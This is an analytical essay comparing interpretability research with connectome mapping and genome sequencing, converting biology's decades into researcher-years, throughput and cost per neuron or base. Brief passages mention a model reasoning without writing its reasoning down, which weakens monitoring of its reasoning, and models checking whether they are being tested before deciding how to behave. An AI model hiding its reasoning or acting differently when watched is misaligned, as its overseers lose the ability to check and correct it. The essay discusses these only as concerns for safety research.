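# Converting the Timescales of Neuroscience and Genomics into Estimates for AI Interpretability

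## What does it mean to give interpretability biology's timescale?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its internal parts. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. The network behind a chatbot has billions of these strengths, and no engineer chooses them. Developers pick a general design and a body of data, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares this with growing a plant or a bacterial colony: the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that comes up. (Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

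A model is a very large file of numbers with no source code to read, so researchers have to reverse engineer it, working out how it functions by observing and altering it without design documents. The word "interpretability" sometimes covers looser methods too, but here it always means this mechanistic kind. For example, Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and followed the computation inside. A "Dallas" feature (a pattern of activity that stands for one concept) set off a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" set off "Austin". Results like that are still rare. The same team found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet holds a billion, the team had found about 3% of them, and a list of features does not yet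 explain how they interact.

Speed matters because models keep improving while researchers try to understand them. In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. By September 2026 Amodei sounded more worried, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Two months later ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its own systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Reading the reasoning a model writes out, the main alternative to looking inside it, may also be getting weaker as a method. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos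 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A safety plan can rely on a usable understanding of such systems if it is five years away, but needs something else if it is fifty years away.

### The argument from biology

People forecasting progress in interpretability usually compare neural networks to brains and cells. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for the public, explains the field's difficulty by likening a language model to the human brain, which neuroscientists are nowhere near decoding. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), a sceptical essay, calls evolutionary biology and neuroscience plausibly the best reference class for large networks, meaning the best set of past cases to forecast from. It quotes Chris Olah, who pioneered the field, as saying that "the elegance of ML is the elegance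 of biology". Evolution and training both keep whatever works, without documenting it. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers also run similar experiments, in which they stimulate or silence one part of a system and watch what else changes.

Written out, the argument about time goes like this:

1. Biologists have worked on brains and cells for many decades and are far from finished.
2. Large neural networks resemble brains and cells in the respects that made those hard: enormous numbers of interacting parts, and no designer to ask.
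3. Systems of similar complexity take a similar number of years to understand.
4. So interpretability will take decades.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which usually goes unstated. This step treats elapsed years as a fixed property of the problem. But calendar time, the years between start and result, also depends on how many people worked on the problem, what instruments they had and what each experiment cost, so it can change even if the brain's complexity doesn't.

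A decent reply is that some research steps cannot begin until an earlier one has finished, and extra workers do not shorten that wait. If biology's decades were mostly spent on such steps, with each idea depending on the one before, then the years might carry over to interpretability after all. We can't tell whether they were from the number of decades alone, so we would need to know what work filled them.

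The second step is contested too. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that much of the apparent tangle in neural networks is a misreading. The example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, rather than two unrelated concepts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. There is no agreed way to measure that percentage, so it is best read as a strong opinion, but one reinterpreted neuron in an old vision network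 is still weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### The same comparison, used both ways

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the pessimistic case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following each molecule, few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons, and no one would get far in understanding an organism by starting from subatomic particles. Scientists study systems with countless weak interactions by looking for higher-level patterns, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same. They also argue that compressing a model into an explanation loses important detail. A modern model fills terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. The explanation will leave out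 odd cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

They also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months to find the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that handle one task. Those parts did the task less well when its format changed slightly, so the explanation was at best partial.

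Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that students of complex systems get further by working from the top down. This is a claim about method, not about how long biology took, so a reader who comes away with "decades" has added step 3 themselves. The claim is also disputable, because biologists learned a great deal about cells by working up from genes and proteins, which are far above subatomic particles and far below behaviour. Their complaint about returns does rest on elapsed time. They write that institutions put talent and "millions of dollars" into interpretability over a decade and a half, with almost nothing to show for it. How damning that is depends on how many millions and how many people were involved.

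*The limited upside of interpretability* comes closer to a conversion between the two fields. Its central idea is computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out how a process turns out is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without stepping through every orbit in between, but ecologists can't do that for a forest. If a powerful AI at work in the world is like the forest, detailed knowledge of its circuits won't yield the predictions that safety requires. The essay then considers the objection that researchers can access a network's internals far more easily than a brain's, and concludes that this would speed up research only moderately. That is a rate for converting neuroscience years into interpretability years, though the essay describes it only as "moderate".

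A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* gave a reply to the first half that seems right. Anyone who roughly knows how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Safety questions may be similarly coarse, such as whether a model checks if it is in a test before deciding how to behave.

The optimistic use of biology starts from a thought experiment. Quintin Pope, in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), imagines that an alien hands over a collection of AIs, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. A research community has a few decades to study them, under miserable conditions:

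- The AIs never stop running, and nobody can copy, pause or rerun them.
- Each one is unique, and its training data are gone.
- Signals inside travel forwards, backwards and in loops.
- To see anything, researchers must open the hardware and insert electrodes, at the risk of breaking it. They get ten electrodes at most per AI, each far wider than the circuits it touches.
- All technology, statistics included, dates from the 1960s.

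Judging by progress on artificial networks, Pope says, these researchers seem very unlikely to find the places that carry the AI's reward signal, in roughly the same spot in every AI, and to steer behaviour by running a current through them. But brain researchers work under the same conditions, and in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that current in certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding and changed what the rat did. Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963.

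The example seriously weakens the idea that a system must be easy to access, or built to be understood, before anyone can do something useful with it. It is weaker evidence that interpretability will be quick. Pope concedes that publication bias and overselling probably make the brain results look better than they are, and that far more total effort has gone into brains than into networks. A success picked from a century of neuroscience is also likely to be better than a typical result. And Pope counts a system as interpretable if people can usefully and predictably influence it by changing its internal states. The rat experiments met that standard without explaining how a rat's brain computes anything.

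Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that networks should be more tractable than organisms, because biologists work with imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers have complete access to the network and can run as many controlled experiments as their computers allow. Goodfire sells interpretability and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about access, and the sceptical essay of 2022 agrees on that point. The two disagree about how much of biology's difficulty came from limited access, and neither puts a number on it.

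### Amodei's forecast

The most prominent forecast for the field is based on a run of good interpretability results, chiefly the tracing of circuits like the Dallas one, not on biology. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI", and worried in the same essay that 5 to 10 years might be too slow. Anthropic also had a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

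Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have put a new date on the MRI since. In September 2026 Amodei argued instead for slowing the improvement of AI, saying that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic did revise its aim. Lindsey explains that the interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks, and now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems the team can solve directly. Neel Nanda, who leads that work, thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with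 him.

These changes make forecasts hard to score, because a team that replaces a distant goal with a nearer one will finish sooner even if it works at the same pace.

### Three units in place of years

To compare biology with interpretability, one needs to know what went into the years. Three units do most of the work.

- A researcher-year is one person working full time for one year, taken as 2,000 hours. Three people for ten years and ten people for three years both come to 30 researcher-years.
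- Throughput, or experiments per year, is the number of measurements or interventions that researchers can make in a year. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. In a neural network the standard kind is activation patching: replacing an internal value during a run and recording how the output changes.
- Cost per intervention is the money spent divided by the number of interventions it bought.

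Some simple arithmetic connects them to calendar time. Suppose a result requires *E* interventions at *c* dollars each, and the field spends *B* dollars a year on them. Suppose it also requires *W* researcher-years of thinking and checking, from *N* people. Then the number of years *T* obeys

*T* ≥ max(*E* × *c* / *B*, *W* / *N*)

and serial steps can only push it higher. Take invented figures: a million interventions at $100 each, on $10 million a year, need ten years. Cut the cost to one cent and the same interventions need about nine hours. But if the result also takes 200 researcher-years and the field has 20 people, the answer is ten years in both cases. So two fields can show the same decade on the calendar for quite different reasons, and cheap experiments shorten only one of the two.

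### Four things "understanding" can mean

Estimating interpretability's timescale from biology's requires an endpoint, meaning the result that counts as finished. People who compare the fields often have different endpoints in mind. Four endpoints cover most of the claims in this debate.

| Endpoint | In a nervous system | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts map | A connectome: a map of the neurons and the connections between them | The connections are in the file from the start; the list of features is far from complete |
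| Explanation of one behaviour | Which cells produce a reflex, and how | The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin |
| Simulation of the whole | A model that reproduces the activity of the entire brain | Anyone with the file can run the network itself |
| Reliable control | Changing a behaviour as intended, without side effects | Removing a tendency to deceive and leaving the rest alone |

AI researchers start with two of the four endpoints, the complete wiring and a perfect working copy, which biologists are still hoping to reach. Yet they still can't explain the model. The decades biologists have spent on those two endpoints therefore don't translate directly into a waiting time for interpretability.

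Neuroscience looks fast or slow depending on which milestone is measured. Within 10 years of Olds and Milner's work in 1953, Heath had extended crude control through reward from rats to people. A wiring map of one small worm took until 1986, 33 years after 1953. After 73 years, there is still no causally accurate model of the human brain, despite the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European effort that *The limited upside of interpretability* cites as a cautionary tale for AI. Pope's optimism draws on the early success with reward, while the cautionary tale draws on the missing brain model.

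The disagreement over Amodei's forecast is similar. An MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active, but as Hendrycks and Hiscott remark, it cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. Amodei could win the bet in 2035 with a scanner that reliably flags deception, even if no one could yet explain step by step how the model deceives.

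## What did mapping nervous systems take in people, experiments and money?

Neuroscientists have reached only one of the four endpoints, the parts map, and only for small animals. Several teams recorded what it took. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and follow each neuron from slice to slice. They also mark the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. The best labour figures are for following the neurons, the step that still needs the most people.

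### The worm

The first animal with a complete map was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, chose it in the 1960s partly because its nervous system looked small enough to map in full. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, counts 15 years from 1969, when Brenner hired John White to take over the mapping, to 1984, when the group finished. (The paper carries the date 1986. The manuscript was 450 pages long, 350 over the journal's limit, and had to wait for money and a slot.)

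Emmons names five people who worked on the worm project. Brenner started it and then worked mostly on genetics. Nichol Thomson, a microscopist, cut the worms into long, unbroken series of slices. Eileen Southgate, a technician, printed the images and traced neurons with White. Donna Albertson, a visiting scientist, traced the worm's throat and the male's tail.

White first tried to avoid tracing by hand. The laboratory bought a room-sized computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it needed an operating system, a text editor and graphics drivers before anyone could start on tracing software. The resulting system was good enough for White's PhD but not for mapping the worm. So White and Southgate marked large paper prints with fine coloured pens, giving each neuron a coloured number. Whenever two trails turned out to be branches of the same cell, they rubbed out one trail's number and renumbered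 it. John Sulston, who joined the laboratory at the same time as White, recalled in a Nobel lecture that the first part, the nerve cord along the belly, went quickly once they worked by hand. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons*, from 2022, reports that tracing the whole worm by hand took a decade.

None of these accounts gives a total in researcher-years, but we can estimate a range. At the low end, two people tracing full time for ten years would be 20 researcher-years, or about 130 hours per neuron. At the high end, all five working full time for all 15 years would be 75, or about 500 hours per neuron. The actual total is probably nearer the low end, because Brenner and Albertson had other work and White spent years on the computer.

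The cost is also an estimate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put it at $16,500 per neuron for the worm, in 2025 dollars, from preparing the sample to checking the tracing. For 302 neurons, that is about $5 million, or $330,000 a year over 15 years. This is believable for a handful of salaries, an electron microscope and a computer.

The tracing was very accurate. Biologists who later made neurons glow in living worms found only one error. But the map was less complete than its reputation suggests. The group pieced it together from five worms, and according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the map had a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord along the belly. Some later researchers filled the gap by assuming, without good reason, that the mapped neurons were typical of the missing ones.

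Nobody published another study of this kind for 26 years. Then Emmons's group mapped the male's tail in two years using mouse clicks and new software. The original work, done with pens, had taken over a decade. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain from the new tools, because Albertson had already annotated most of the tail images in the 1970s.

### The fly

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the whole worm. The fly teams first used a neural network to group the image pixels that belong to the same cell. One type of network detects the membranes between cells. Another starts inside a cell and fills outwards until it reaches an edge. Both types mistakenly split some neurons into pieces and join others together. People then correct the shapes by hand, which is called proofreading.

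Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, mapped the "hemibrain", a large part of the fly's central brain with about 25,000 neurons. Proofreading took over 50 researcher-years in about two calendar years, so on average at least 25 people were at it full time. Four years later came FlyWire, a map of a whole fly brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that its 139,255 neurons took about 33 researcher-years of proofreading. Per neuron:

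- Hemibrain: 50 × 2,000 hours ÷ 25,000 neurons = 4 hours
- FlyWire: 33 × 2,000 hours ÷ 139,255 neurons = 0.47 hours, or 28 minutes

A good part of the eightfold drop comes from FlyWire's neurons being shorter on average. More than half of them (77,536) lie entirely in the fly's visual areas, where the average neuron is 0.69 mm long, against 2.13 mm in the central brain. Better automatic tracing is a weaker explanation, because a network traced the hemibrain too, and FlyWire used the older type of network, which needs less computation.

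Adjusting for neuron length gives a rough correction. FlyWire's neurons have a combined length of about 149 metres, so 66,000 hours of proofreading comes to 27 minutes per millimetre. If proofreading time is proportional to length, an average central-brain neuron took about 57 minutes and a visual one about 18. The drop from the hemibrain's four hours to the central-brain figure is therefore roughly fourfold rather than eightfold. FlyWire's proofreaders also worked mostly on the thick "backbones" of neurons rather than the fine twigs, although Dorkenwald and colleagues found the two maps similarly accurate.

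*Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*, a 2022 review, estimates that automatic tracing cut the work of mapping the fly's central brain, about 40,000 neurons, from around 2,000 researcher-years by hand to about 30. That is a drop from 100 hours per neuron to an hour and a half, a factor of nearly 70. The 2,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but 100 hours per neuron is not far from the low-end figure for the worm, which White and Southgate actually traced by hand.

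The labour per neuron has hardly changed since then. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the 166,691 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Proofreading took about 44 researcher-years, or 32 minutes per neuron.

None of these totals includes taking the images or writing the software. Berg and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months, which is more than seven microscope-years before the proofreading. FlyWire used images and synapse detection that other groups had already produced and shared. The tracing networks also took years of engineering. Half an hour per neuron is therefore the human labour needed to add one more neuron once the tools and images exist, and it greatly understates the work behind the whole project.

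"Researcher-year" is also a loose term, because not everyone who did this work was a researcher. FlyWire's proofreaders included biologists from more than 50 laboratories, paid professional teams, and volunteers recruited from an online game about tracing neurons. The professionals practised on an average of over 200 cells each before working on the real data. Proofreading takes skill, but one person can correct the tracing of a neuron without waiting for someone else to understand a different one, which is why Scheffer and colleagues could fit 50 researcher-years of work into two calendar years.

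Someone has to decide when even a parts map is finished. In FlyWire, 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses belong to a proofread neuron. Raising that to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments, and Dorkenwald and colleagues left the rest to better imaging and tracing.

### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. The worm cost $16,500 per neuron, so the cost per neuron fell 165-fold in about 40 years, halving roughly every five years.

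The $100 figure is about the right size, but it is uncertain. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, applies it to fruit flies instead in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The main zebrafish project was still proofreading when Schons wrote. After hundreds of trial-and-error attempts, its members had recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged the same animal's brain. This had cost more than $10 million since 2019, or at least $140 per recorded neuron, including the activity recordings but not the remaining proofreading.

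| Project | Neurons | Total | Per neuron | What the total covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (Emmons; Zanichelli and colleagues) | 302 | 15 years, five people, about $5 million | $16,500; very roughly 130 to 500 hours | Preparing samples through to checking | A measured count of hours |
| Fly hemibrain (Scheffer and colleagues) | About 25,000 | Over 50 researcher-years | 4 hours | Proofreading | Imaging, software |
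| FlyWire (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 139,255 | About 33 researcher-years | 28 minutes | Proofreading | Imaging, synapse detection, software |
| Male fly (Berg and colleagues) | 166,691 | About 44 researcher-years | 32 minutes | Proofreading | 13 months on seven microscopes, software |
| Zebrafish larva (Schons; Zanichelli and colleagues) | 70,000 recorded | Over $10 million so far | About $100 | The total includes activity recording; the $100 is for the map alone | The rest of the proofreading |

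Proofreading time also depends on the kind of neuron. Schons puts it at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is far larger and more branched. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. At 40 hours each, proofreading them all would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million researcher-years. This estimate is too high because many of the neurons are smaller.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons, writing three years later, sees a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million, thanks to three developments:

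- A gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can image it.
- Protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour.
- PATHFINDER, a Google tracing program that Schons credits with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold.

I doubt the $100 million.

An 80-fold cut to 2.8 billion hours of human work still leaves 35 million hours, which $100 million would cover only at less than $3 an hour. The plan therefore needs the barcodes to remove nearly all the remaining work, which nobody has yet shown across a whole brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is easier to believe. Still, the expected time to map the same brain fell from as much as 17 years to about five because the tools changed. This drop is evidence against step 3 of the argument from biology,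 though both numbers are forecasts.

### Recording and intervening

A connectome comes from dead tissue. To learn what the connections do, neuroscientists need recordings and interventions in a living animal.

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Schons puts the number at about five in the 1980s, which at that pace would have grown to roughly 260 by 2025. But Zanichelli and colleagues report several thousand with electrodes, and about a million in the mouse cortex with calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope.

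Most of that jump came from switching from electrodes, which in the 1980s sampled each cell about 200 times a second, to imaging, which samples each of a million cells about 20 times a second. By the figures in Schons's essay, measurements per second rose from 1,000 to 20 million, or 20,000-fold, though Schons writes 1,000-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues, who also allow for sampling speed, find about a hundredfold improvement since 2008.

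A recording of a million neurons is still far from complete, since it covers only a little over 1% of a mouse's brain. The worm has only 302 neurons, and the best recordings capture about half of them. When the worm can crawl freely, they capture less than a third, because it bends and swings its head too much for current software to follow.

Interventions are scarcer than recordings. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 ordered pairs (302 × 301) in which one neuron might affect the other. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light while imaging the others, and measured 23,433 pairs in the worm's head, about a quarter of the total. They published the results in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), 37 years after the wiring map came out.

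In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose to cover the rest by breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. The average worm would have two such neurons, in random places. A machine would move the worms under a microscope, a flash of light would switch on the neurons that carry the protein, and the microscope would record the other neurons. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one rig, running continuously, could handle about 50,000 worms a year, or roughly one every ten minutes.

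One rig-year, or 50,000 worms, is enough to test each of the 90,000 neuron pairs about 330 times, because each worm's light-sensitive neurons are tested against all the others at once. Any given neuron will be light-sensitive in about 50,000 ÷ 150, or 330, worms. That makes some 30 million pair tests in all, before subtracting failures.

Haspel and colleagues write that a year of this would densely sample the inputs to every neuron. That seems right for single inputs, but neurons also respond to combinations of inputs. A given pair will turn up in only about two worms (50,000 ÷ 22,500), and a given trio almost never will. More rigs would help with pairs, but as combinations get larger, their number grows much faster than anyone can add rigs.

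Haspel and colleagues also estimate that fitting a model of the whole nervous system might take as little as 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (The paper converts this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) One rig could process 900 worms in a week. They stress that the data estimate is very uncertain because it rests on simplified mathematical models of neurons. The 50,000 a year is also a design figure, and it assumes automatic handling, whereas earlier experiments relied on a lot of human labour.

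If the design figure is roughly right, one machine could test every pair of neurons in the worm in about a year. It took decades to reach that point partly because the technology didn't exist. Worm neurons are so small that inserting electrodes is still difficult, and biologists first had to develop proteins that glow when a neuron is active, proteins that switch neurons on with light, and a colour code for telling the 302 neurons apart. These steps had to happen in sequence, and they took up calendar time without adding many interventions. No number of extra people could have run this experiment in 1986.

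### What the maps left unexplained

A finished map doesn't by itself explain behaviour, though the worm's map came close for some behaviours. White and colleagues could see from the wiring which motor neurons should drive the worm forwards and which backwards, and they confirmed it by killing each group with a laser. Martin Chalfie and Sulston traced the circuit for recoiling from a light touch in the same way. But most behaviour depends on a dense ring of neurons in the head, where Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent. Almost any neuron could reach almost any other in a few steps.

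The images also lack much of the information needed for an explanation, such as how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts, and (in the worm) whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Some signals bypass synapses and travel as hormones. Haspel and colleagues cite a series of studies in which the worm's wiring predicted its neural activity poorly, and nobody has yet simulated its whole nervous system faithfully. In their map of the fly, Scheffer and colleagues also left out electrical connections between neurons because their microscopes could not reliably detect them at the resolution they used. FlyWire's fly map lacks them too.

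Few people have worked on turning maps of nervous systems into working models. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which means building computer models that reproduce a brain's internal workings. They guess that including neighbouring fields would raise the total to no more than 5,000. Even if 500 people had worked on emulation every year from 1986 to 2025, which is surely too many for the early years, the total would be about 20,000 researcher-years.

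## What did decoding genomes take in people, experiments and money?

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, written in four chemical "letters" called bases. The human genome has about three billion of them. Decoding a genome can mean reading its bases in order, called sequencing, or finding out what its genes do. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. A sequence is a map of parts, like a connectome, while knowing what a gene does is closer to explaining a behaviour. Biologists have become enormously faster at sequencing but hardly any faster at finding out what genes do, so what genomics suggests about interpretability depends on which of the two a forecaster compares it to.

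### Reading the first genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded by governments and charities, formally began on 1 October 1990 and ended in April 2003. No machine could read a chromosome from end to end, so teams cut the DNA into pieces, read each piece several times, and used computers to fit the overlaps back together. More than half of the human genome is repeated sequences, so many pieces look alike. The teams first needed maps of landmarks along each chromosome to know where a piece belonged.

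They spent much of the time up to 1995 on these maps and on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and the worm *C. elegans*. Pilot projects on human DNA began in 1996. By March 1999 they had produced 480 million bases, as NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* reported, and full-scale sequencing could start. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side together with the Department of Energy.)

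| Date | Years since the start | Human sequence produced |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1998 | 8 | About 6% completed |
| March 1999 | 8.5 | 480 million bases, 260 million of them finished |
| November 1999 | 9.1 | 1 billion bases |
| March 2000 | 9.4 | 2.18 billion bases |
| June 2000 | 9.7 | Working draft: about 85% assembled, 24% finished |
| April 2003 | 12.5 | 99% of the gene-containing part finished |

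The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP* reports that the first billion bases took four years and the second took less than four months. Dates from two other sources support the second figure. NHGRI's *Billion Base Pair Celebration* dates the party for the first billion to 23 November 1999, and the Human Genome Project's *Human Genome Sequence 2/3 Complete* (2000) places the second billion in early March 2000. The four years must count from roughly the start of the pilots, because the first billion took just over nine years from the project's formal start.

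By autumn 1998, the project had completed about 6% of the sequence in eight years, or 0.75% a year. It finished four and a half years later. At the earlier rate, it would have finished in about 2124.

Waiting for more data would not have helped the forecast much. By November 1999, sequencing one billion bases had taken nine years, and extending that rate gives three billion in 2018. Even a more generous rate of four years per billion gives late 2007. The working draft came out in June 2000.

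A forecast based on throughput would have been far more accurate. *Human Genome News*, the project's newsletter, reported worldwide capacity of about 200 million bases a year in 1998 and projected at least 600 million for 1999. At the 1998 rate, the remaining 2.8 billion bases would have taken 14 years rather than 125. NHGRI wrote in its 1998 plan that capacity would have to grow two to three times, which would shorten the wait to between five and seven years. NHGRI called its target of finishing by the end of 2003 "highly ambitious, even audacious", and the project finished eight months ahead of it.

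Some of the jump in 1999 and 2000 reflects a lower standard, because the project had decided to publish a draft with gaps first and fix it afterwards. According to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), over 60% of the draft sequence was less than six months old. Finished sequence grew more slowly, from 6% to 24% in the same 20 months. That is still nearly 11 percentage points a year, about 14 times the 0.75 points a year of the first eight years.

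Sequencing the human genome took 13 years or 32, depending on what counts as finished. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 99% of the gene-containing part as finished in April 2003, but this leaves out long repetitive stretches such as the centres of chromosomes. Researchers published the first complete human genome in 2022.

### The project's money and people

American funding for the Human Genome Project rose from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. The yearly figures total about $3.8 billion. The project had received $1.86 billion of this, nearly half, by the end of September 1998, when 6% of the sequence had been produced.

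Extrapolating linearly from dollars spent would therefore have misled almost as badly as extrapolating from years. At $1.86 billion for 6%, the projected cost of the whole sequence would have been $31 billion. Researcher-years and dollars describe what a project took better than calendar years do, but they don't predict what the rest will take if throughput is about to change.

Most of that money didn't pay for reading human DNA at all. It also covered maps, the genomes of other species, new technology and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and the finishing another $150 million. With the maps and earlier sequencing, the first human genome cost somewhere between $500 million and $1 billion. (NHGRI also gives $2.7 billion as the total American cost of the project, well below the sum of the yearly figures. Much of the gap is probably inflation,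 since the lower number is usually quoted in 1991 dollars.)

The labour is harder to estimate. In 2000 the project reported having about 1,000 scientists at 16 institutions. If all of them worked full time for the 15 months of the draft, it took 1,250 researcher-years, at a cost of $240,000 each including machines and chemicals. That seems plausible. Assuming the same 1,000 people for the whole project gives 12,500 researcher-years, which is probably too high because much less money was available in the early 1990s. But MIT News' *Number of genes in human genome lower than previously estimated* counts more than 2,800 scientists on the 2004 paper describing the finished sequence, so the figure of 1,000 surely leaves out people who came and went.

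Extra people explain only part of the acceleration. In March 2000 the project was assembling 12,000 bases a minute. The same number had taken 20 minutes three years earlier and a year or more in 1980. New sequencing machines, which the centres began installing in June 1999, raised output about eightfold in eight months. These machines ran the DNA through thin tubes instead of slabs of gel, and read it with fluorescent dyes instead of radioactive labels. Other groups had spent years developing both techniques. Those early years were also part of the work of decoding the genome, though they produced hardly any human sequence.

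### The price of a genome since 2001

NHGRI kept tracking sequencing costs at the centres it funded. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, puts the cost of a human-sized genome at $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in May 2022, the last entry. The cost fell about 190,000-fold, halving about every 14 months. Over the same period, computing power that doubled every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, would have improved only about 1,300-fold. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen more slowly than the cost of sequencing, halving about every five years.

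The cost of sequencing a genome fell very unevenly. Up to 2007 the centres kept refining the chemistry used in the Human Genome Project, and in 2006 a draft still cost about $14 million. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once, and within that year the cost dropped from about $3 million to well under $1 million. Extrapolating from 2001 to 2007 would not have predicted this drop, just as the 1998 straight-line projection did not predict the draft genome.

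The earliest and latest costs in the series aren't for quite the same thing. NHGRI explains that the figures since 2008 are for re-sequencing, in which a computer lines up the fragments against a reference genome. The first genome had to be sequenced without one. The series also leaves out the costs of developing new technology, assembling the sequence and interpreting it. The $500 therefore covers producing the letters but not finding out what they mean.

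A fairer comparison uses a genome at least as good as the original. In August 2026, researchers published the first complete genome of a living person with both parents' chromosomes assembled separately. Adam Phillippy, a senior scientist on that work, put the cost of such a genome at about $5,000 and the original project's at about $5 billion in today's money, according to the Taiwanese news report *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). This would be a millionfold fall, but the $5 billion covers the whole programme. NHGRI's figure for the sequence alone is $500 million to $1 billion, which gives a 100,000- to 200,000-fold fall before adjusting for inflation, close to the fall in the official series.

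Prices are still falling. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026), which sells sequencing machines, advertised a "$60 genome". That is a price, which NHGRI warns can be higher or lower than cost, so it can't simply be added to the series.

### How many genes do biologists understand?

There is no agreed test for when someone understands a gene. A full understanding would cover what its protein does chemically, what that contributes to the cell, and what happens to the organism when it fails. In *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space*, Sinha, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2018) used the amount scientists have written about each gene as a stand-in, which a computer can count.

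Their unit is the full publication equivalent, or FPE. Each paper that mentions any protein is worth one point in total, which the method divides among the proteins in proportion to how often the paper mentions them. A paper that names protein A 30 times and protein B 10 times gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. Written as a formula, the score of gene *i* is

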